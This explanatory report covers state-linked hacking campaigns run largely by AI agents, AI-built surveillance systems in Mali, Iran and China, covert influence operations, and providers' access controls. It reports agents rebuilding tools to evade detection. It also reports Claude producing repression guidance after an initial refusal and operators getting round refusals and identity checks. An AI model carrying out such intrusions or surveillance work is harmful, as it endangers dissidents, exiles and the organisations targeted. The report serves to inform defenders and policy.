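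The group used AI in every phase. Agents gathered information on targets, set up the infrastructure for deceptive emails, ran parts of the intrusions and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also helped the group keep access to compromised accounts and rebuilt its tools after security products detected them. In the email operations, people stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

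### How people and agents divided the work

| Part of the operation | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People | People, with agents compiling lists from public sources |
| Reconnaissance | Agents, with almost no guidance | Agents |
| Breaking in | Agents, once a person had approved | Agents ran parts of the intrusions under the operators' direction |
| Handling stolen data | Agents sorted it, and a person approved what to take | Agents extracted and organised it |
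| Maintaining tools | Mostly existing open-source tools | Agents modified and rebuilt the group's own tools |
| Main human role | Approving key steps | Directing intrusions and refining the automated workflows |

GTG-1002's operators supervised the work and approved each stage. The operators of GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking group, mostly kept an automated system running, although they still directed some intrusions themselves. They automated more of the supporting work than GTG-1002 did, such as preparing infrastructure and maintaining tools, which accounts for much of the labour in a long espionage campaign.

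It is hard to say which campaign was more autonomous, because Anthropic gave no percentage for GTG-20006. It also did not report any invented findings in that case. The later models may have made fewer errors, or the operators may have become better at catching them, but Anthropic published no error rate for either group. The comparison does suggest that agents had moved from an apparent experiment into the routine work of an espionage group within about a year.

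### Attacks that companies attribute to China

The strongest evidence from outside Anthropic concerns a group that Microsoft tracks as Storm-0940 and describes as aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) links the group to an attack on ConnectWise, whose software IT firms use to manage their clients' systems. The group carried out this unauthorized attack with ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

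A hacking group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state used AI agents to try to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that organisations have on a cloud service. The agents made 2,900 attempts a minute, according to Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. Most attempts failed, but Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that the group had broken into organisations in government, defence, aerospace, finance and energy since September. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

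The security company CrowdStrike tied a second campaign, in October, to Vapor Panda, a group based in China that also used ARTEX. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malicious software at nine of them. CrowdStrike uses the name Panda for groups it links to China, but being based in China does not by itself prove that a group acted on government orders.

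ARTEX appeared in July 2026, and attackers adopted it within weeks. GitHub, the site that hosted its code, no longer carried it after 8 October, but this did little to stop copies from spreading. A count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet found 8,427 by late November, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the code came down. Security researchers and companies testing their own networks run some of these panels.

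### What Google reported

In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were only beginning to show interest in building agents. By September, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing systems that scanned targets, handled their own failures and collected credentials. CyberInsider, a security news site, said the trend involved both criminals and state-backed hackers. In the September report's best-known case, a financially motivated attacker, not a state, used agents to build and launch a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours.

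John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that it was safe to assume every threat actor now used AI in some way and had benefited from it. Defenders can reasonably work from this assumption, but it is not evidence about any particular government.

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish without human involvement. The system found weaknesses, then prepared and launched attacks on them. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google inferred from comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian, but did not attribute the operation to a state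 or a named group. Many criminals also speak Russian, and the targets do not look like obvious priorities for an intelligence service.

The same report did include a likely espionage case, in which a group linked to China was building an automated attack framework. Google said the framework was still under construction, so the case is better evidence of what the group intended than of what it had achieved. Google also found open-source attack frameworks used in activity against a US aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia. Otto names no sponsor for that activity.

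### The FBI warning

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement bodies. (The Trump administration has told agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence".) The FBI names ARTEX as one example of a wider move towards largely automated attacks.

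The FBI did not attribute the campaigns to any state or group, announce arrests or name the agencies targeted, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda used ARTEX in the same period, so some of the activity may be theirs. But ARTEX was free to download, so finding it in a network does not show who used it.

Earlier that week, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian networks, had gone a little further, reporting that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It gave no total and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. But its statement still matters for the argument over Anthropic's report, because CISA does not sell AI models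 and sees incidents from the victims' side.

### How autonomous are these campaigns?

Part of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "autonomous". It can mean that an agent carries out a step by itself, decides when to move on to the next one, or chooses whom to attack. GTG-1002's agents carried out nearly all steps by themselves, but people made the main decisions about when to proceed and whom to target. In Google's November case, no one intervened during the intrusion, although somebody had built the system and started it. The Hacker News concludes that humans chose the targets and oversaw the work in the campaigns documented so far, though Google's case may be an exception on oversight.

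Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to find targets and start attacks without human help. But the damage that Unit 42 could confirm came from attacks the person had carried out manually. The operation would have looked highly autonomous if measured by the number of actions the agent took, even though the human was responsible for the successful break-ins. Unit 42's summary identifies the attacker's language, but that is not evidence of a government sponsor.

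GTG-10007, another group in Anthropic's 2026 report, worked in a similar way. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in the city of Changsha, and two were undergraduates. Their agents collected foreign military and policy documents while the operators were away, and surveyed government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. The operators focused their own hands-on work on victims within China. Anthropic calls this espionage and notes that the collection matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not name a state sponsor. The students may have been contractors, or they may have been building a portfolio for employers, since one was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

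Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* groups seven incidents, including the Unit 42 case, a database extortion scheme, and an autonomous attack on Taiwan that the island's digital ministry confirmed in August 2026. All seven involved agents and weaknesses in victims' access controls. These similarities help defenders prepare, but they cannot show that China ordered the attack on Taiwan.

### Chinese accusations and American disclosures

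Most of these reports come from American companies, and they describe few operations by the United States or its allies. Such operations may not be rare, because a provider's abuse reports cover customers who broke its rules. They would normally leave out a US agency that used a model under contract or ran its own copy.

China has also accused the United States of hacking. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people as employees of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games' computer systems. The police offered a reward but published little technical evidence. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long intrusion into the centre that keeps China's official time. Chinese investigators released a more detailed technical report on that case, listing 42 hacking tools. Both accusations mainly concern conventional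 hacking, so they reveal little about American use of AI agents. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence, a complaint critics made about GTG-1002 as well.

More is publicly known about American preparations than about American operations. In November 2025 Forbes reported that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, a start-up developing AI for offensive operations. The contract shows that the military wanted such tools, but not whether it has used them against anyone. The Biden administration's 2024 framework set safeguards for self-directed malicious software, which suggests that officials at least expected the question of using it to arise.

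Documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggest that the NSA sought to automate espionage before language models were available for the task. They describe a system called TURBINE, designed to control malicious software on millions of computers with little human attention. TURBINE followed rules its programmers had written in advance. A language model can also interpret an unfamiliar network and choose what to try next, which used to require a trained person.

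### Speed, scale and cost

According to The Hacker News, CISA judges that agents have mainly let attackers use the same tactics against the same weaknesses, but faster and against more organisations at the same time. Microsoft makes a similar point in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026), noting that agents work through nights, weekends and holidays and can try several ways into a system at once.

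Most of the attacks failed. GTG-1002 broke into a handful of about 30 targets, and Vapor Panda planted malicious software at fewer than one in twenty of its own. So many failures would take up a lot of a human team's skilled labour. With agents, each additional attempt takes little human work, so a group can fail often and concentrate its people on the few networks it gets into.

Nobody has published a budget for any of these operations, so the claim about cost is based on the labour that agents replaced. Models and computing power also cost money, and GTG-1002's framework took effort to build. The savings are clearer when groups can download a framework for free. Defenders' costs also rise if detecting a group's tools no longer slows it down, as with GTG-20006. However, Anthropic says only that attackers can now outpace new detections "at least in theory".

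Speed can expose an attack, which is a particular problem for spies because they usually want to remain unnoticed. Google found that the automated tools it studied left conspicuous traces, and the FBI lists rapid bursts of network traffic among the signs of an ARTEX attack. A criminal who steals data and leaves within hours may not mind being noticed, but an intelligence service that hopes to read a ministry's mail for years has more reason to slow its agents down or use them mainly for work outside the victim's network.

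Hackers' techniques may be changing in one area, the discovery of new software flaws. One of GTG-10007's workflows identified more than a dozen possible flaws unknown to the manufacturer in one month. Google counted 22 such flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Otto does not report how many of these flaws were found with AI, or how many of the attackers worked for states. If agents are responsible for much of the increase, fixing known weaknesses will protect organisations less well than it used to.

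For now, most of the FBI's advice is familiar, such as exposing fewer systems to the internet and limiting what each credential can access. The main change is that the FBI now recommends that organisations revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, then have security staff review those actions.

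## How have security services used AI agents against dissidents and populations?

Security services have also used AI agents against exiles, religious communities and, in Mali, almost everyone with a mobile phone. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a series of such operations. The account holders worked for, or hoped to sell to, security bodies in China, Iran, Mali and probably the Gulf.

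Claude did three kinds of work for security services. As an engineer, it wrote software that a service then used for surveillance. As an analyst, it read collected material and wrote reports on people. In one case it also did part of the job of a case officer, an intelligence officer who recruits and manages informants. A service that relied on Claude to read posts or translate conversations needs another model to continue after the provider bans its account, but it can keep using software that Claude has already written.

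### Mali's interception platform

The clearest example of AI used for engineering is Lakana 360, the platform that the consultant in Bamako built for Mali's state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État (ANSE). It collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile networks. The networks have about 25 million SIM cards, roughly one per inhabitant, though some people have several and others none.

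The platform can also recognise people by voice after they change SIM cards, flag those who use encryption or a VPN (a service that hides internet traffic from the network), and infer that a secret meeting has taken place. ANSE can put people on watch lists tied to particular areas and match them against the national biometric register and other state records. A language model writes an intelligence dossier for any phone number ANSE chooses.

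The dossier tool originally required a warrant. The consultant then reclassified it as a national system, turned the warrant check off by default, and set no limit on how long ANSE could keep the results. Anthropic says that "the operator" requested the change, which could mean the consultant or the agency. A phone company's power to refuse access without a court order offers little protection once an intelligence service collects directly from every network. Anthropic does not say whether the companies cooperated.

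Local models produce the dossiers, so the ban on the consultant's account did not affect the platform. Claude did not read the intercepted material. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) describes the platform as an app that Anthropic "could not disable".

No outside investigator appears to have confirmed the details of Lakana 360. Press coverage such as AfriqueITNews' *Le Mali a utilisé l'IA Claude pour espionner ses citoyens* (2026) repeats Anthropic's account without adding evidence. However, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have independently documented the detention and abduction of opposition figures, journalists and activists under Mali's military government. The authorities have also suspended six French news outlets since 2022, according to *Broadcast suspension and arrests of journalists*, an account of the military's years in power.

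In June 2026 the government also jailed two prominent journalists who had criticised its press-freedom record and its losses to insurgents, as the Committee to Protect Journalists' *In Mali, 2 more journalists arrested under cybercrime law for criticizing authorities* (2026) reports. Both had appeared on a broadcast discussion programme days earlier, so the police probably did not need an interception system to find them. A platform like Lakana 360 would be more useful for finding people who talk to journalists in private. Nobody has publicly linked Lakana 360 to a particular arrest.

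### Iranian units and a shared case file

In Iran, two units used Claude for both engineering and analysis. Anthropic banned 16 accounts they operated. One unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across the provinces. The organisation claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The other unit worked in Qom, a centre of religious learning south of Tehran.

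Both units recorded what they gathered in Arman, a case-management system that the government probably controls. A person's file in Arman contains their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab labelled "action". The two units shared no code or staff, yet each asked Claude to fix the same technical problems in the system. This suggests that officials were using AI to repair an everyday office tool.

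The Qom unit mainly used Claude for engineering. Its best-developed product was a Firefox add-on that posed as a guide to prayer times and collected the identities of social media users in bulk. The unit also built tools to match phone numbers with names and to unmask users of messaging services. The other unit used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts, about one for every 4,000 tweets. Sifting through so many posts to find so few accounts used to be expensive.

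The figure of 6,388 profiles comes from the organisation itself, which had a motive to inflate it for its superiors. The link to the state is better established, because Anthropic found evidence that the units carried out tasks for senior officials and vetted candidates for government posts. Anthropic does not report what happened to the owners of the 39 accounts.

Other Iranian users also built surveillance tools. One designed parts of a domestic system that combined number-plate recognition with interception of mobile phone identifiers. The same user analysed the membership of a private Telegram group of 244 people. Another developed malware and presented it to Iranians as a way round censorship, so the people most likely to install it were those trying to avoid state control. Anthropic says the first user was developing software for Iranian state systems, but it does not name a state body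 behind the second.

### Chinese police and security desks

In the Chinese cases, operators used AI mostly for analysis. In the religious-affairs operation, one operator apparently ran four lines of work at once, covering senior Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and the Tibetan administration in exile, and the spiritual movement Falun Gong. Claude translated and summarised sources in several languages and put the results into standard Chinese-language dossiers.

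Each dossier had to list the target's activities related to China, any scandals and possible "handles", a Communist Party term for leverage over someone. The desk also gathered birth dates, immigration dates and floor plans of religious buildings. Some targets were well-known church leaders, but others were private citizens, and one was an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

Anthropic does not explain how it arrived at its figure of thousands of investigations a month for this office, or what counts as an investigation, which could be anything from a summary of someone's recent posts to a full dossier. The claim that one office replaced many teams is harder to judge because Anthropic did not publish the size of those teams.

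A second set of accounts did "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Besides the cyber police unit that used Claude Code for its daily reports, it involved a user whom Anthropic describes both as a police academy student and as a police academic. That user got Claude, after an initial refusal, to write guidance naming ten private citizens for "control". The guidance assigned people to categories of treatment:

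- Officials would stop some of them from delivering petitions, the formal complaints that Chinese citizens can take to higher authorities.
- Police would summon others for a "talk", which in practice means a coercive interrogation.
- Others would have their movements and communications closely monitored.

Anthropic does not say whether the police acted on the guidance. The document is weaker evidence of repression than the cyber police's daily reports to their supervisors, because the user may have been a student. But it shows that a model will turn a report about discontented citizens into a list of measures against them.

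The third user in this group, a local state security bureau, produced daily briefings on dissidents and organisations abroad. It asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey, and details of film screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human-rights conference. Organisers often publish such details, so the bureau may not have learned any secrets. Anthropic does not report any incident at the events, but it considers these requests the most serious part of the case because they resemble the scouting that precedes an operation.

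The bureau also wrote a manual for its method, including an instruction for Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. With a manual, colleagues with no particular interest in AI can do the same work, and they can continue after the person who devised the method leaves. The manual is the best evidence in the Chinese cases that an institution had adopted the technology, and not just a few curious employees.

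A fourth Chinese operation prepared "public opinion" briefings for officials. Claude scored foreign news coverage by political sensitivity, replaced "Taiwan government" with "Taiwan authorities", and put phrases such as "human rights violations" in scare quotes. Some briefings recommended enforcement measures that only a state could carry out. The system handled between 15 and a little over 30 articles on a typical day, a workload one or two clerks could manage. Anthropic found that the extent to which the bureaucracy had adopted these capabilities was new, but the capabilities themselves were not.

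### A commercial product in its pilot stage

S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, the surveillance vendor in Anthropic's cases, was developing an AI analyst to sell. The account that Anthropic connected to the company sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf into six groups, such as clerical, military, young and diaspora, and labelled people as supporters or opponents of their government. It produced briefings in formal Arabic, with opinion scores for each Gulf nationality and recommended counter-arguments. It had also prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts, apparently for later use.

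Outside evidence supports this account. In February 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories published an investigation of S2T based on a company brochure found in leaked Colombian military files. The brochure advertised fake accounts that could infiltrate private chat groups, collect their member lists and eventually help break into members' devices. The functions Anthropic saw closely match the early stages of that process. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, while the product was still a pilot, and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets.

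### Recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria

A Chinese-speaking operator used Claude to do part of a case officer's job in an operation against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. The operator wanted to recruit people who could report on units of the new Syrian Army that some Uyghur fighters had recently joined. China regards those units as terrorist.

The operator used other software to copy conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude organised the material and profiled people who might be open to recruitment because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned with the cause. The operator was particularly interested in people with relatives still in Xinjiang. A recruiter would need help from China's domestic security bodies to use those relatives as leverage, which is one reason to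 suspect a link to the state.

Claude then rated how approachable the candidates were, wrote messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked each message's dialect, military terms and psychology. The operator offered people payment for information, but Anthropic does not report whether anyone accepted.

A person still ran the conversations, and Anthropic suspects that the results went to a human case officer. The model therefore replaced an interpreter and a regional specialist more fully than the officer, who would still have to meet and pay informants and judge whether they were telling the truth.

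The operation extended beyond fighters to civilians. The same user located Uyghur businesses in Syria and planned a campaign against exiled Uyghur journalists, especially those at the *Uyghur Post*. The plan included mass complaints to social media platforms, efforts to discredit the journalists and networks of fake accounts. Had the operation been confined to fighters, it would have looked like ordinary espionage, since many governments recruit informants inside armed groups.

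### Who was behind these operations?

The confidence levels in these cases vary, and for several of them Anthropic gave none.

| Operation | Main role of the AI | Anthropic's judgement about who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Lakana 360 in Mali | Engineer | Likely an independent consultant working with ANSE; no confidence level |
| Two Iranian units | Engineer and analyst | Units associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies; high confidence |
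| Religious-affairs desk | Analyst | A Chinese government-aligned intelligence operation; no confidence level |
| "Stability maintenance" | Analyst | Users linked to municipal police and state security bodies in China; no confidence level |
| "Public opinion" briefings | Analyst | A contractor with Chinese government clients; medium confidence |
| Uyghurs in Syria | Analyst and case officer | A Chinese government-aligned operation, run by a contractor for state security; low confidence in the contractor's role |
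| S2T's product | Analyst | S2T or someone acting for it; no confidence level |

Contractors or vendors may account for four of the seven operations. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a business that wants government clients may build or advertise a system that no government ever uses. The user in the Syrian case, for example, also wrote bids and brochures for surveillance platforms. A brochure shows what a contractor thinks officials want to buy, but not whether they bought it. There is less doubt about the Mali case, because Anthropic says the agency had already deployed the platform.

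As with hacking, the sample largely leaves out governments that buy computing and AI services openly, as Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 did from Microsoft.

### OpenAI's evidence on China

OpenAI found similar Chinese activity before Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and debug code for tools that monitored social media. Other companies' models powered the tools themselves.

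Eight months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described a user planning a social media "probe" to search for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another user, who OpenAI thought was probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of journeys by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Others asked ChatGPT who funded a critical account on X and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but received only public information that did not answer their questions.

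OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used either tool, and said the activity looked like the work of individuals rather than large-scale adoption by institutions. Less than a year later, Anthropic's account of the security bureau's manual points to more organised use. But the two companies see different customers, so the contrast may not reflect a change over time.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from status reports that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit. The reports described what they called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes from them that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. The tactics included forging documents and impersonating US officials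 to intimidate critics.

Some of the work took place offline. According to Taiwan News, the user described the arrest of a young woman in China over a pro-Taiwan post and said operatives distributed hostile flyers near critics' homes, then circulated them online. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained" in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

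All of this rests on a single user's account, as CyberScoop notes, and people tend to present their own work favorably in status reports. But OpenAI also found online activity that matched some of the tactics the user described. Its findings make the kind of Chinese operation that Anthropic reported more believable, though they don't confirm any particular case. They give only partial support to the idea that AI is replacing security service staff, since one office may have shrunk to a single operator while another campaign used AI alongside hundreds of employees.

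### Covert influence operations

States have used the same models to influence opinion while hiding their part in it. Anthropic has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and against critics of Emirati conduct in the war in Sudan. Its operator ran about 300 fake social media accounts, created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament. The operator also wrote the UN testimony for two named speakers, and neither speech was meant to mention the Emirates.

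In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to write daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner mercenary group founded in 2017. The material praised Russia and the Central African government, attacked France, and appeared to come from local journalists. The operator also tracked opposition politicians and forged government documents. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Anthropic links the operator to a part of the Wagner network that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly controlled since late 2023. The research group All Eyes on Wagner supplied the original tip and independently confirmed the identities of those involved.

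Most of the influence operations that Anthropic found attracted little or no genuine attention. The company rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (material confined to a single community on a single platform) to six. The Emirati operation reached category three because it appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic could not show that it had changed policy or drawn wide public interest. The Russian one reached category four because it had a radio station. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The difference came mainly from the popularity of the accounts that posted them, so operators who use AI to write propaganda more easily still need an audience.

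Surveillance does not have this difficulty, because a dossier is useful even if only one person reads it and the person it describes doesn't believe it or know it exists.

### Does AI change whom governments target?

Anthropic's Jacob Klein thinks that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing its targets. Services are "effectively automating parts of the job", Klein said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. The list of victims supports this view, because Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong practitioners, Hong Kong democrats and Iranian exiles were all targets of their governments long before language models were available.

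The way providers find such cases may exaggerate the continuity, though. Investigators can recognise a file on a Tibetan monk as state surveillance because they know the history, but a file on tenants who complained about a landlord would be harder to recognise, even if a security bureau had ordered it.

Klein's argument also holds better for categories of people than for individuals. A church may have been a target all along, but much has changed for an ordinary member who has a file only because watching the whole congregation now takes little work. Anthropic makes a similar point about hacking, saying that lower costs make "previously marginal targets viable". The religious-affairs desk's targets include private citizens, which is consistent with this, but nobody has published figures on whom the desk watched before it had AI.

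Mali fits Klein's description least well. Lakana 360 collects data from every network before anyone has become a suspect, so it can reach the whole population. The Snowden documents showed that mass interception already existed, but the agencies they described had large budgets and thousands of engineers. Mali, one of the world's poorer countries, needed one consultant. AI may therefore affect which governments can watch a whole population more than it affects whom rich governments choose to watch. This conclusion is tentative, because Anthropic does not say what interception equipment ANSE already had, and commercial vendors were selling such systems to governments well before 2026.

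Even when surveillance becomes cheaper, detaining someone still takes officers, vehicles and cells, so a model that produces names faster than the police can act on them may only add to their backlog. Other measures take little effort once a service has a name and a file. A coercive "talk" takes an officer an afternoon, and a call to a relative in Xinjiang takes a few minutes.

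## How do providers decide who may use their most capable agents?

Every operation that Anthropic and OpenAI disrupted depended on an account, and a provider can turn a customer away before the first request. Companies choose most of these access controls themselves, because the laws for developers do not require them to check customers' identities. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act contains relatively little on malicious use of agents, although the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against misuse.

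Providers control access more strictly as an agent's abilities become more dangerous. Ordinary customers may only need to be in a supported country and have a valid payment method, while a team that wants to test attacks on a power grid must pass a review involving the US government.

### Countries and payment methods

OpenAI lists the countries and territories where developers may connect their software to its models. Anyone who uses or offers the service elsewhere may lose their account. The company also blocks customers whose payment method comes from outside the listed countries, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Users can disguise their location more easily than their means of payment, since banks usually ask for proof of identity.

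These country restrictions keep out casual users and organisations that follow the terms of service. They also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. A human-rights group inside Iran loses access to Claude just as the police do, and probably has fewer ways to get around the restriction. OpenAI warns that customers from supported countries may have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported one, and may still see an error after they return.

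### Ownership

Restricting access by location alone does not stop a Chinese company from gaining access through an office in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore began to consider who owns a customer as well as where it operates. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of a country Anthropic does not serve, including any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such countries.

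Anthropic said it blocked sales to Chinese firms because authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It acknowledged that companies from restricted countries had kept using its models, partly through foreign subsidiaries. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, although Anthropic's terms already prohibited use there.

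The rule works best against a subsidiary that appears openly in its parent's accounts. It is less useful when a local person is the nominal owner, or when a company with an unobjectionable owner works for a security service. The Malian consultant, for example, needed a government client but no foreign parent company. The rule also excludes honest businesses, since a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore loses access even if it has never dealt with an intelligence service.

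### Identity and business checks

Anthropic has begun to ask some users for identity documents. It may ask when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine account checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Scans, digital IDs and employee badges are not accepted. Someone who applies on behalf of an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

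This makes it harder to open accounts under invented names or with copies of other people's documents. Users must also give sensitive information to another company, Persona Identities, which holds the images for Anthropic. TechRadar reported that some users worried about how the companies might store and use their data. Exiles have more reason to worry than most, and some may be unable to pass because Anthropic does not accept expired documents and a hostile government can refuse to renew a passport.

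The checks do not yet cover everyone. A state-linked user who needs only the ordinary models may never see one.

### Vetted access for security work

The use of agents for cybersecurity is difficult to control because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Both look for weaknesses in software, and defenders may need to write code that exploits a weakness to prove it is real. Providers therefore block much of this work by default and relax the restrictions for customers they have vetted.

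Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming reported weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the development of tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
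| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Higher tiers require more evidence. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

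Government teams can also apply for Red Team Access. They must name their leader, give their rough size and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the tests in advance. They must also show certifications, public work or a redacted test report. In October, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they were more likely to pass on or repurpose the capabilities. It also considered whether a government could compel an organisation to share its access. These criteria address misuse by states more directly than any document check, but Anthropic has wide discretion in applying them.

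OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for most defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing. Individuals may apply only for Blue, and governments have a separate application route. Red customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model. A contract does not guarantee access, and customers may not resell their access or pass it on.

Vetting gives skilled defenders tools that a blanket ban would deny them, but it also creates extra work and leads to mistakes. Individuals in Daybreak need a physical security key, and the programme is not available in every region. If a person fails verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the decision or give details of the checks behind it, so an applicant who has done nothing wrong may have no way to find out why the application failed. OpenAI also had to remove some individuals' access after a technical error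 in its verification process, and told them to apply again.

### Holding back the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release. OpenAI offered its own cyber tools more widely to verified users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic soon expanded its programme, Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access.

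Anthropic now offers its most powerful model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is on general sale with safeguards that block or limit risky work, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes. Because both use the same underlying model, the difference between what the public and vetted customers can do depends on the safeguards, which may fail or block harmless requests.

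A third option is to give people the model's results without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) introduced a service in which Mythos scans a company's code and lists weaknesses with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. The service would be of little use to a spy who wanted to break into someone else's network, but it is also less flexible for an honest researcher.

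Holding back a model gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before similar abilities spread, but the advantage may not last long. On a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench, Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic's ordinary range, scored 67.6 percent without its safeguards. Mythos 5.1, which the company still reserved for vetted users, scored 61.7 percent, and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent. While a model is restricted, organisations without access have to protect themselves with weaker tools.

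### How state-linked users got in

The country rules did not stop several of the operations Anthropic has reported. Anthropic does not serve Iran or China, yet security bodies in both countries used Claude. The published cases include only users who gained access, so they do not show how many the rules blocked.

Attackers can also get around identity checks by using stolen credentials. In one criminal case, Anthropic found that attackers had used a genuine customer's account for about three weeks with a stolen API key, a password that lets software use an account. Providers have responded with stricter rules for vetted users. Anthropic requires customers in its verification programme to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys in the lowest tier on 15 December. OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses.

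Some users buy access through resellers, so the provider may know the reseller but not the person giving the instructions. A ban on resale gives the provider a reason to close such an account, but only after someone notices the resale. Contractors are even harder to exclude because they may be who they say they are. In the Malian case, a passport and a business registration could have confirmed the consultant's identity without revealing that the work was for an intelligence service.

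In many of these cases, the strictest checks also cover the wrong abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI designed their vetting programmes for security work to control access to hacking abilities. But a security bureau that compiles files on dissidents mainly needs a model to read, translate and summarise, as ordinary customers do. Providers could hardly vet everyone who asks for a summary of social media posts, so they have to detect this misuse after granting access.

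### Why did the known cases involve weaker models?

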